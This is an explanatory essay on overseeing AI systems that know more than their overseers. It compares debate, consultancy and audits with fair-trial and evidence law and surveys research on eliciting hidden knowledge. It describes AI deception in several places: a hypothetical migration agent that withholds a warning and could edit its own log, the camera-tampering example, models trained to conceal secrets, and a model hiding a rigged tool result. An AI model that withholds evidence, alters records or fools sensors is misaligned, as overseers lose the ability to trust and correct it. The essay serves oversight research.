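# Overseeing AI systems that hold far more of the evidence than their overseers: methods and lessons from fair-trial law

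## How AI oversight and fair-trial law each deal with one-sided evidence

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces or does. The overseer, which may be a person, a team or a weaker model, often sees much less than the system saw. For example, a model may read forty thousand emails for a law firm and return a two-page memo with six quotations, and the partner who relies on it reads only the memo. Courts have dealt with a similar imbalance for far longer. In such cases, the police or a large company holds the evidence, the other side has little of it, and a judge who witnessed none of the events must decide. Courts in Europe and the United States have responded with duties to share evidence and with substitute procedures for cases where a party cannot have all of it.

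In both settings, the judge is whoever gives the verdict, which in AI experiments may be a human or a weaker model. An access gap is a difference in what evidence two parties can see, while an ability gap is a difference in how well they can reason about evidence they both see. A judge who has never read a contract faces an access gap. If she reads it but cannot follow the tax clauses, she still faces an ability gap. Many AI experiments create only an access gap, by hiding a text from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats earlier researchers' caution that hiding a text reproduces only part of the problem, because superhuman systems will probably outdo people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge at once.

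### Why overseers need help

In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine hiring a physicist to answer questions and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and incorrect answers, because the layperson cannot tell them from good ones. Training an AI system on human ratings creates the same incentive once the system knows more than its raters. The researchers also cite a case in which the evaluator lacked access to some of the evidence. An agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip that the human evaluator watched.

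Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the failure these methods should prevent. If raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training a model on their ratings teaches it to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Such a model can mislead by stating falsehoods, but also by quoting evidence accurately and leaving out whatever would change the raters' judgment.

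### Debate, consultancy, cross-examination and audit

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater who expects an able opponent does best by telling the truth. Michael and colleagues ran an experiment with human debaters in place of AI systems. Two debaters read a science fiction story roughly 28,000 characters long and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story. On each turn a debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer, and chose when to stop. AI researchers also use "debate" for groups of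 models that discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two uses, since only the version with a judge is a form of oversight.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an AI adviser argued about a factual claim about COVID-19, and it argued for the right answer only half the time. The split is even because Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a lone adviser may be wrong and nobody is there to point it out. A real assistant may well be right more than half the time, so consultancy experiments don't show how often users go wrong in practice. Judges in several hidden-text experiments did better with debate than with consultancy,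 but results on tasks without a hidden text have been mixed.

Cross-examination means questioning a party or witness to test earlier statements, usually on behalf of the other side. In AI debate, Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of its opponent, frozen at the moment the opponent made the disputed statement, and quote the answer to the judge. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an example using prime numbers. A dishonest debater says that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the lower range, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the upper. Asking the earlier copy which range 5 belongs to shows that either one of the two counts is wrong or the total includes 5 twice.

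An audit is an examination of an AI system by people or tools that did not build it. Debate usually concerns one question, whereas an audit can cover a system's behaviour across thousands of cases. An auditor checking a model that scores benefit claims might submit pairs of applications identical except for the postcode and compare the scores. This requires only black-box access, which lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its internal activations (the values it computes while running). *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists data, code, documentation, logs and organisational procedures among the things an audit reviews, and says the terms of the audit should fix access rights in advance. It also recommends logs that record the data used, the model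 version, the output for each input and the decisions of human operators. Without such records, an auditor can test how the system behaves now but may be unable to reconstruct its past behaviour.

### The right to a fair trial

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing in criminal cases and in disputes over civil rights. The European Court of Human Rights has derived more specific principles from it. The Court's Registry summarises these principles in guides that do not bind the Court. One of them, the *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), covers criminal cases.

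Equality of arms requires that each party have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. It does not require identical treatment. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint that a prosecutor had stood on a raised platform, because this did not hamper the defence. In civil cases, the Court found breaches where a national court heard only one of two key witnesses, and where a party without legal aid faced a far wealthier opponent. The legal aid case shows that the principle covers more than access to documents. So does the Court's remark that a party may struggle to challenge an expert's report without an expert of its own, since having an expert remedies a gap in ability.

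The right to adversarial proceedings gives the parties the opportunity to know of, and comment on, all evidence and observations filed to influence the court's decision. It overlaps with equality of arms, but it can be violated even when equality of arms is not. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a cantonal court had sent the Swiss Federal Court observations on an appeal, and neither party received them. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of equality of arms, because the parties were equally ignorant, but unanimously found a violation of the right to adversarial proceedings. It made little difference whether the observations had swayed the Federal Court or contained anything new, because only the parties could decide whether a document called for comment. The European Court has softened this position in some later civil cases where a reply could not have changed the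 outcome.

The disclosure duty is a party's obligation to hand over relevant evidence, including evidence that hurts its own case. In criminal cases, Article 6 generally requires the prosecution to give the defence all material evidence in its possession for or against the accused. Evidence about other evidence also counts as relevant, such as material bearing on whether a statement is reliable or a record is complete. Prosecutors may not decide alone what is relevant. The European Court of Human Rights has held that their own sifting, with no further safeguard for the defence, falls short of Article 6 even where the law obliges them to consider facts on both sides. The duty is narrower in civil cases, where the adversarial principle does not oblige a party to send its opponent documents that it has not put before the court. Wider civil duties come from national procedure, such as American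 discovery.

None of these entitlements is absolute. A state may withhold evidence to protect national security, to protect witnesses at risk of reprisal or to keep police methods secret, but only so far as strictly necessary. The court must then make up for the resulting disadvantage with another procedure, called a counterbalancing safeguard.

American courts derive similar duties from the constitutional guarantee of due process. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) discusses *Goldberg v. Kelly*, in which New York City had cut off welfare benefits first and offered a hearing later. The Supreme Court required notice and a hearing beforehand, with a real chance to contest the evidence. In criminal trials, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, whereas the European rule also covers evidence against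 them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes how courts decide what procedure someone is due in other settings by weighing three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's own interest. Courts have also applied due process to automated decisions. *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts how a federal court sided with Houston teachers whose school district had relied on a secret scoring algorithm, because they were "denied any meaningful opportunity to ensure correct calculation of their scores".

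### Who corresponds to whom

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compares debate to a trial in which the parties try to persuade a fact-finder who did not witness the events. The roles correspond roughly as follows.

| In court | In AI oversight | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution or company that holds the file | The AI system, together with the developer that keeps its logs and weights | The AI is also the one under examination |
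| Under-informed party | Opposing debater or auditor | In many experiments both debaters have read everything |
| Judge or jury | Overseer, or the human or model that gives the verdict | The judge may know less than either party |

Which legal rules suit AI oversight depends partly on the fact that the AI is the one under examination. A prosecutor and an AI system both hold the file, but the prosecutor makes the accusation, while the AI has to answer for its own work. A company defending a lawsuit over its own records is therefore usually the closer model. A designer who copied criminal procedure wholesale would be unsure whether to give the AI the prosecutor's duties or the defendant's protections.

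Consultancy also has a legal counterpart, in which one party addresses the judge and the other side neither hears the argument nor replies. The European Court of Human Rights treats this as inadmissible in a contested case. An auditor who receives only what the developer selects is in much the same position as a defence lawyer whose opponent chose which evidence to hand over, and the legal principles apply to such audits with little adjustment.

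Fair-trial rules on equality of arms transfer less well to debate, because they protect the parties, and in a debate it is often the judge who lacks evidence. Michael and colleagues' debaters had equal and complete access to the story, which would satisfy equality of arms, but the judge saw at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. *Nideröst-Huber* concerned the reverse situation, in which the court had read something the parties had not. Equal access helps an uninformed judge indirectly, because each debater can notice what the other omits and has a reason to mention it if it helps their own case. Neither debater has a reason to raise a fact that helps neither side, so the judge will not learn of it however equal the debaters are. A designer who wants the judge to see such facts needs a separate duty of disclosure, owed directly to the judge.

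### Can evidence law guide the design of debate?

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer working on AI policy, argued in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* that evidence law can offer lessons for AI debate. He noted that courtrooms are among the few places where people argue before human judges with very high stakes and under strict limits on what they may say. Parliamentary and electoral debates also have high stakes, but fewer limits and less concern for truth. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and relevant evidence is admissible unless a rule excludes it. Most of evidence law consists of exclusions, many of which exist because fact-finders are fallible. A court may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its value. Other rules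 limit evidence of a person's character, statements made out of court, and the use of past convictions to discredit a witness.

O'Keefe saw two uses for these exclusions. They list types of argument that long experience has shown tend to mislead human judges. Designers could also enforce the exclusions, by training debaters to avoid such arguments or by having a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate. Shah, who reviewed the proposal, thought it sensible but noted that evidence law is specialised to questions of guilt or innocence. He expected some of its lessons to generalise but warned that evidence law as a whole might not.

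A commenter pressed further, asking why the rules of evidence would have evolved toward truth rather than toward the legal system's other purposes, and whether the people who changed them might have been mistaken about which evidence misleads. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated aim, and that the low bar for relevance fits this aim because anything that should shift a rational person's probabilities is admitted by default. He argued that the system's other aims are mostly handled outside evidence law. For example, time limits on lawsuits serve finality, and the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. He conceded a few exceptions within evidence law, chiefly the privileges that keep conversations with a lawyer or a spouse out of court, but pointed out that judges read these narrowly because they obstruct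 the truth.

That answers the question about purpose fairly well but leaves the question about mistakes mostly open, since a rule can aim at truth and still rest on a wrong guess about jurors. Courts throw out "perfectly good Bayesian evidence", such as rumours about a defendant's whereabouts, according to an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The guess about jurors also matters more when the judge is an AI model. The 2026 finding that people correct their judgments through debate, while weaker AI models do not, is a reason to doubt that both need protection from the same arguments. Exclusion also reduces what the judge sees, so for an overseer whose main problem is limited access to evidence, O'Keefe's list looks more useful as warnings attached to evidence than as a filter that removes it.

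Lawyers disagree about whether adversarial trials find the truth. Michael and colleagues collect the main complaints: the more skilful advocate has an advantage, prosecutors have more money and better access to laboratories and crime scenes, surprise evidence catches the other side unprepared, and trials cost so much that defendants plead guilty to avoid them. Some of these problems need not arise with AI. The same model can argue both sides, which removes most differences in skill, and a long debate between models is cheap. The complaint that hostile advocates distort the facts still applies, and Michael and colleagues leave open whether weighing two distorted accounts leads to the truth. They also consider the inquisitorial alternative, in which a neutral magistrate investigates. An AI magistrate would need a reliable incentive to seek the truth, and creating that incentive is the problem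 debate is supposed to solve.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An overseer can do things to an AI system that no court can do to a witness, such as copy it, run it again on the same question with one document removed, or retrain it. Barnes and colleagues' form of cross-examination depends on copying, so when they tested it on people they had to use substitutes, such as teams of two whose members could not freely confer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which each side may also inspect the other's internals and show the judge signs of problematic reasoning. These powers make some legal remedies less useful, since courts rely on testimony and inference partly because they have nothing better. But only those who control the weights have these powers. An outside auditor with black-box access can do little more than repeat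 a question, so the ordinary litigant's position is still a fair guide to the auditor's.

Retraining also changes what a verdict does. A court's judgment settles a dispute between particular parties. When developers use debate for training, each verdict becomes a reward that shapes the next version of the debaters, so the system learns to exploit weaknesses that a judge shows repeatedly.

The two fields also differ on rights. European judges weigh the accused's rights against the public interest, and any restriction must leave the essence of the defence intact. AI systems have no settled rights to weigh, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* treats the entitlements of AI persons as hypothetical. An overseer therefore does not have to give the system an equivalent of the right to silence, and can demand a full record without asking whether the demand is fair to it. The overseer must still weigh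 other people's rights, because logs contain users' private messages, model weights are trade secrets, and some records would help attackers. Courts' experience with withholding evidence to protect third parties is directly relevant to these cases.

Trials also serve aims besides accuracy. The European Court of Human Rights links the right to comment on every document to litigants' confidence in the workings of justice, and it can find a violation without asking whether the missing document would have changed anything. It reviews whether the procedure was fair, does not retry the facts, and leaves the weighing of evidence largely to national courts. A long line of judgments approving a safeguard is therefore good evidence that judges consider it fair, but weak evidence that it leads to correct verdicts. Courts rarely find out which of their verdicts were wrong. Michael and colleagues could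 show each debate judge the right answer when the debate ended and count the errors. A rule borrowed from the courtroom can therefore be tested on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it.

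## Finding out what the overseer cannot see

An overseer who knows only that the AI has more evidence than she does cannot tell which remedy to ask for. For example, a longer summary does not help if the problem is that the AI could have edited the file it summarises. An access map helps her identify the problem. It is a table with one row for each piece of evidence and columns for who can see it, who can verify it and who controls it.

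### Drawing an access map

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI agent to move its customer database from an old server to a new one. The agent works overnight and reports that it moved everything safely. Its log has 1,000,000 entries. The overseer, an operations manager, sees a one-page summary written by the agent and the result of a test that the agent chose and ran. The test shows that every table has the same number of rows on both servers.

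The overseer finds the rows of the map by listing, for each claim in the summary, what would exist if it were true and what would exist if it were false. If the move damaged some records, the old database would still hold them intact, the log might contain warnings, and the hosting provider would have its own record of the commands that ran. The overseer verifies an item by checking it against something the agent does not control, and the agent controls anything it can create, change, delete or select. The overseer should fill in the control column from the permissions on each account, because an account that could have changed a file may have done so without anyone noticing.

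| Evidence | Who can see it | Who can verify it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | Agent, overseer | Database administrator | Agent |
| Test result | Agent, overseer | Database administrator, by rerunning the test | Agent |
| Log of 1,000,000 entries | Agent, administrator | Hosting provider, in part | Agent, whose account can edit the file |
| Old database | Agent, administrator | Administrator, from an earlier backup | Administrator, until the company switches the server off |
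| New database | Agent, administrator | Administrator, by comparing it with the old one | Agent and administrator |
| Provider's record of commands | Hosting provider | Hosting provider | Hosting provider |
| The model's internal activations | The model's developer, if it saved them | The developer, in part | The developer |

The overseer can see two of the seven items on the map, both of which the agent controls, and she can verify none. The administrator can already compare the two databases, so an hour of the administrator's time would probably help the overseer more than a copy of the log.

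Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a live environment for a test one. The agent admitted the error, but backups restored only part of the data. One response is to split control, as in PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026). One model drafts a change and rehearses it on a copy of the database, a second reviews the request alongside measurements from the copy, and only a conventional program can write to the live system. In the company's tests, models acting alone broke live databases 13 times. The split design blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. PostgresAI sells database tools, so it has an interest in the result.

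### Five gaps and a test for each

Suppose two things went wrong during the move. The new database allows only 100 characters for an address, so 3,000 longer addresses lost their endings, although the row counts still match. The agent also made a temporary copy of the customer table on a third server and never deleted it. The overseer could miss these faults for five reasons.

The overseer may not have received the evidence. The log contains a warning about the addresses that the agent left out of the summary. To test for evidence she wasn't shown, she finds the items in the map that would support each sentence of the summary and checks whether she has them. The claim that all records transferred correctly depends on the log and the two databases, none of which she has.

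If the company then sends her the whole log, it will be too long for her to read. At five seconds an entry, a million entries would take about 174 eight-hour days. She can detect this problem by multiplying the number of entries by the reading time for each and comparing the result with the time she has. Reading only a sample takes less time, but a sample can easily miss a rare warning.

If a colleague pointed her to the right line, "value truncated to column width", she might still take it for a note about formatting. This would be an ability gap, because she would have the evidence but not understand it. To test for this gap, the company can give her a dozen short extracts from past moves whose outcomes it already knows and see whether she can pick out the moves that lost data. Asking her whether she understands the line is a poorer test, since people who misread something usually don't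 know it.

The agent's account could also edit the log file. Closer reading won't show whether the agent did so, because a carefully edited log looks ordinary. To identify evidence the agent could have altered, she asks whether its account could have written to, deleted or replaced the item at any time since it was created. If so, she should treat the item as the agent's own statement until it matches a record from elsewhere, such as the hosting provider's.

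Finally, the map has no row for the copy on the third server because nobody thought to list it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a study of tools that answer questions about a model's internal state, describes the same difficulty in auditing. Someone searching a model for a secret goal cannot say beforehand what the goal is or point to past instances, which makes this the hardest and most important case. The overseer can still measure how often she misses evidence she doesn't know exists. A colleague stages several practice moves, hides a leftover copy or some other surprise in each, and counts how many she finds. A second person can also draw up the map independently. If each lists items the other missed, there are probably more that neither listed.

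### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Hard evidence is evidence the listener can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two traditions in economic theory: models of cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie freely, and models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman and Milgrom introduced models of verifiable disclosure in 1981. Many real situations fall between these two extremes.

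The agent's summary is cheap talk, whereas a comparison of every address on the two servers is hard evidence because the administrator can repeat it. On its own, the log deserves little more trust than the summary because the agent could have edited it, even though its length and technical detail make it look like hard evidence. Hard evidence can also mislead when it is selective. In Michael and colleagues' debates, for example, the debaters chose which verified quotations to present.

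In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much a receiver can learn from cheap talk alone. In their model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own strategy, the sender reports only which range the truth falls in, not its exact value. Under some further assumptions, the receiver also does better when the two sides' interests are closer.

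Exact reports break down when the agent and the overseer prefer different schedules. Suppose repairs to the new database could take anything from 0 to 100 hours, with every amount equally likely. The agent's training rewarded database moves that look clean, so it aims for a schedule 10 hours shorter than the repairs need. Each side dislikes going over its preferred number of hours as much as falling short of it. If the overseer believed exact figures, the agent would report 40 hours for a 50-hour repair. She would learn to add 10, the agent would start subtracting 20, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

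A vaguer report can still be reliable. Suppose the agent can say only "under 70" or "over 70", and the overseer then schedules the middle of the reported range, 35 or 85 hours. If the repairs need exactly 70 hours, the agent wants her to schedule 60, which is 25 away from both options, so it has no preference. If they need any other number of hours, it prefers the truthful report. But if it wanted her to schedule 25 hours too few instead of 10, even this report would be unreliable, and she could learn nothing from what the agent told her.

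According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if the sender and receiver fully share interests, but the sender's messages tell the receiver nothing useful if their interests are strictly opposed. The receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model knows how far the sender's interests differ from her own. An overseer rarely knows this about an AI, and without that knowledge she cannot work out how much of its report to believe.

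### Why identical observations defeat every rule

There is a more basic limit, which holds whatever the AI's interests are. Let *o* stand for everything the overseer observes, including the answers to any questions she asks. A decision rule gives, for each possible *o*, a probability *r(o)* that she accepts the work. Suppose that an honest AI and a dishonest AI would each produce the observation *o* with the same probability *P(o)*. Summing over all possible observations gives

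P(accept | honest) = Σ *r(o)P(o)* = P(accept | dishonest).

If this shared probability is *p*, the rule wrongly rejects the honest AI with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly accepts the dishonest one with probability *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1, as they would if the overseer tossed a coin. A more intelligent overseer is still using some rule *r*, so she does no better.

An overseer can do little to tell an honest AI from a dishonest one when both lead to almost the same observations. If the probability of any set of observations differs by at most δ between the two AIs, then any rule's probability of accepting the honest AI is at most δ higher than its probability of accepting the dishonest one. For example, if damage to the database changes what the overseer sees only one time in twenty, the best rule accepts sound moves at most five percentage points more often than damaged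 ones.

In the database case, a sound move and one that shortened 3,000 addresses can produce the same summary and row counts. To tell them apart, the overseer has to change either what she observes or what the agent may say. She could have the administrator compute a checksum for the address column on each server. A checksum is a short number that almost certainly changes if any character does. Or she could refuse general assurances and require the agent to list every column in which a value changed, with a query that the administrator can run to confirm each entry. A dishonest agent could still leave out the addresses, but it would then have made a specific false statement that the administrator can expose. Training that makes dishonest AIs rarer raises the trust that reports deserve on average, but it does not help her tell whether an honest AI wrote this one.

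### The altered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to a video they like. One plan keeps the thief out. Another lets the thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so no way of judging the videos will favour the plan that keeps the thief out.

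More cameras would change what people observe, and the researchers think installing many independent sensors is sensible. But they are unwilling to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor at once. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Their alternative is to ask the AI. To predict that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the AI must in some way represent the tampering. This is latent knowledge, information that a model holds and uses but does not report. Developers could train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions about what the model represents, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. This training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, or a human simulator, which works out what a person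 would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the people who label the cases ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for training data that would separate the two. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person, and labels the outcome knowing what they did. A reporter that imitates the second person would now get some answers wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would get those answers right and still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody understands. They found a similar counterexample when AI assistants helped the operator. They deliberately set a strict standard,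 under which a single plausible failure counts against a method. Their argument therefore shows that these methods are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the problem by training a model under several levels of oversight, then asking it to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The model must then extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it had in training, and at that point a translator and a simulator would begin to give different answers.

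### Drawing out what a model knows

Experiments on current models are more hopeful than the worst case, at least for secrets that researchers planted. In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations could usually recover the right answer.

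Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman and then said it had no information about the user's gender. The best methods needed no access to the model's internals. The auditor wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Reading the internals helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case the secret does not appear in the internals. The researchers also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, a hint that the database overseer would not have about the third server.

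Some models hide facts even when researchers have not planted the behaviour. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tests Chinese models on 90 questions about politically sensitive topics, which the models often answer falsely but sometimes correctly. They answered truthfully more often when they continued plain text outside the usual chat format, when they were first given examples of truthful answers, or after training on honesty in unrelated subjects. Asking a censored model whether its own answer was false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. No technique removed all the false answers. The researchers scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model, a reference that overseers will often lack.

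The search is harder when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit to, and set an AI investigator to find them. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Even the higher figure is generous, since the investigator could submit ten guesses per run. Some tools turned up good evidence, but the investigator ignored it, lost it among the noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

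*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, introduced a way to turn a model's activations into text. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scored higher when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original. One of their cases resembles the database agent's report. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model's instructions said the user could not see the tool's output. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before calling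 the tool, and a separate technique supported this. References to deception appeared only as the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI auditor investigating a model that researchers in an earlier study had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain false statements about the text the model was reading, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes rather than single claims and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

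Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method in November on office tasks that a broken tool had made impossible. They kept the cases in which a small model invented a result and didn't say so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as invented. Scores on this test varied too much between training runs to be useful for comparing versions of the method. A short final stage of training that rewarded true statements made the descriptions more accurate. Longer training of the original kind made them less useful for some auditing tasks, even though the activations rebuilt from them kept getting closer to the originals.

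Results on ordinary behaviour are weaker. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviours that models showed without special training, and asked an AI to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations, including Anthropic's, made the AI's predictions better than they were with the transcript alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Reading a model's internals can reveal more than reading its conversation only if the internals contain information that the conversation lacks, and a secret planted by training meets that condition by design.

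If an overseer can run the model again, it is often simpler to make the change and see what happens. One model in Karvonen and colleagues' collection misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigators replaced two misleading names in the code, the model misdescribed it in only 1 of 30.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that tools for reading activations can also develop blind spots for the concepts they should reveal. If such a tool's output included shortened addresses, the database overseer would have good reason to ask the administrator to compare the address columns, but she should ask for the comparison even if it didn't.

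## Choosing between one AI adviser, two opposed debaters and a single critic

The operations manager in the database example could ask an administrator to compare the address columns. Many overseers have nobody like that to ask, and only AI systems have read the evidence. Such an overseer can question one AI adviser (consultancy), judge between two AI systems arguing for opposite answers (debate), or have one system criticise another's answer. Researchers have compared these schemes since 2018, and the results depend heavily on whether the judge could see the evidence.

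### When the judge cannot see the evidence

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) explained their proposal with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of objections, not everything that could be said about either place. If each debater always gives its best reply, the end of that line shows which recommendation survives.

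Irving and colleagues ran an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI agents saw the whole picture and argued by revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. Competition between the agents raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. The agents chose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. Irving and colleagues considered this essential, because debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

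The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges who had not read a full text one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The judges did no better with the arguments than without them. Adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference either (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Michael and colleagues point out that these judges had 90 seconds with the text, and may have learned as much by skimming it as from the arguments. The debaters also faced at most one rebuttal, so they had less reason to fear being exposed.

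In their own experiment, described earlier, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely and let her prolong the debate. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, a dishonest consultant withheld the key evidence and the judge failed to extract it. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had overlooked something useful. In 33% of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could answer her reasoning. Requiring one more round would prevent this last kind of error.

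Judges were also overconfident in consultancies. Each judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability she assigned to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she prolonged the session. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying "50%" at the start and stopping. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always gave her chosen answer a probability of 74% would have averaged about −0.83 before the deduction for length, so much of the shortfall came from misplaced confidence.

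Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, and debate lost its advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and it often repeated quotations. It was also bad at misleading judges, who chose the right answer 87% of the time when it argued alone for a wrong one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more effective in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, the debating model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Both sides could quote the hidden story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The transcript could not exceed 900 words. The table compares their results with those of Michael and colleagues. In every row, the lone adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

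| Who judged whom, with the text hidden | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| People judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the advantage of arguing for the truth grew with skill. With more persuasive consultants, the judges became less accurate, because selecting for persuasiveness helped false cases more than true ones. An overseer who chooses a lone adviser by how convincing its users find it may therefore choose the one most able to mislead her.

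### An adviser that chooses its own side

A real adviser usually argues for the answer it thinks is right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both advisers that were assigned a side and advisers that chose their own, using nine sets of questions. For three sets, the advisers could read an article that the judge could not. For the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and other subjects, the judge had the same information as the advisers. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and models of equal or lesser ability judged.

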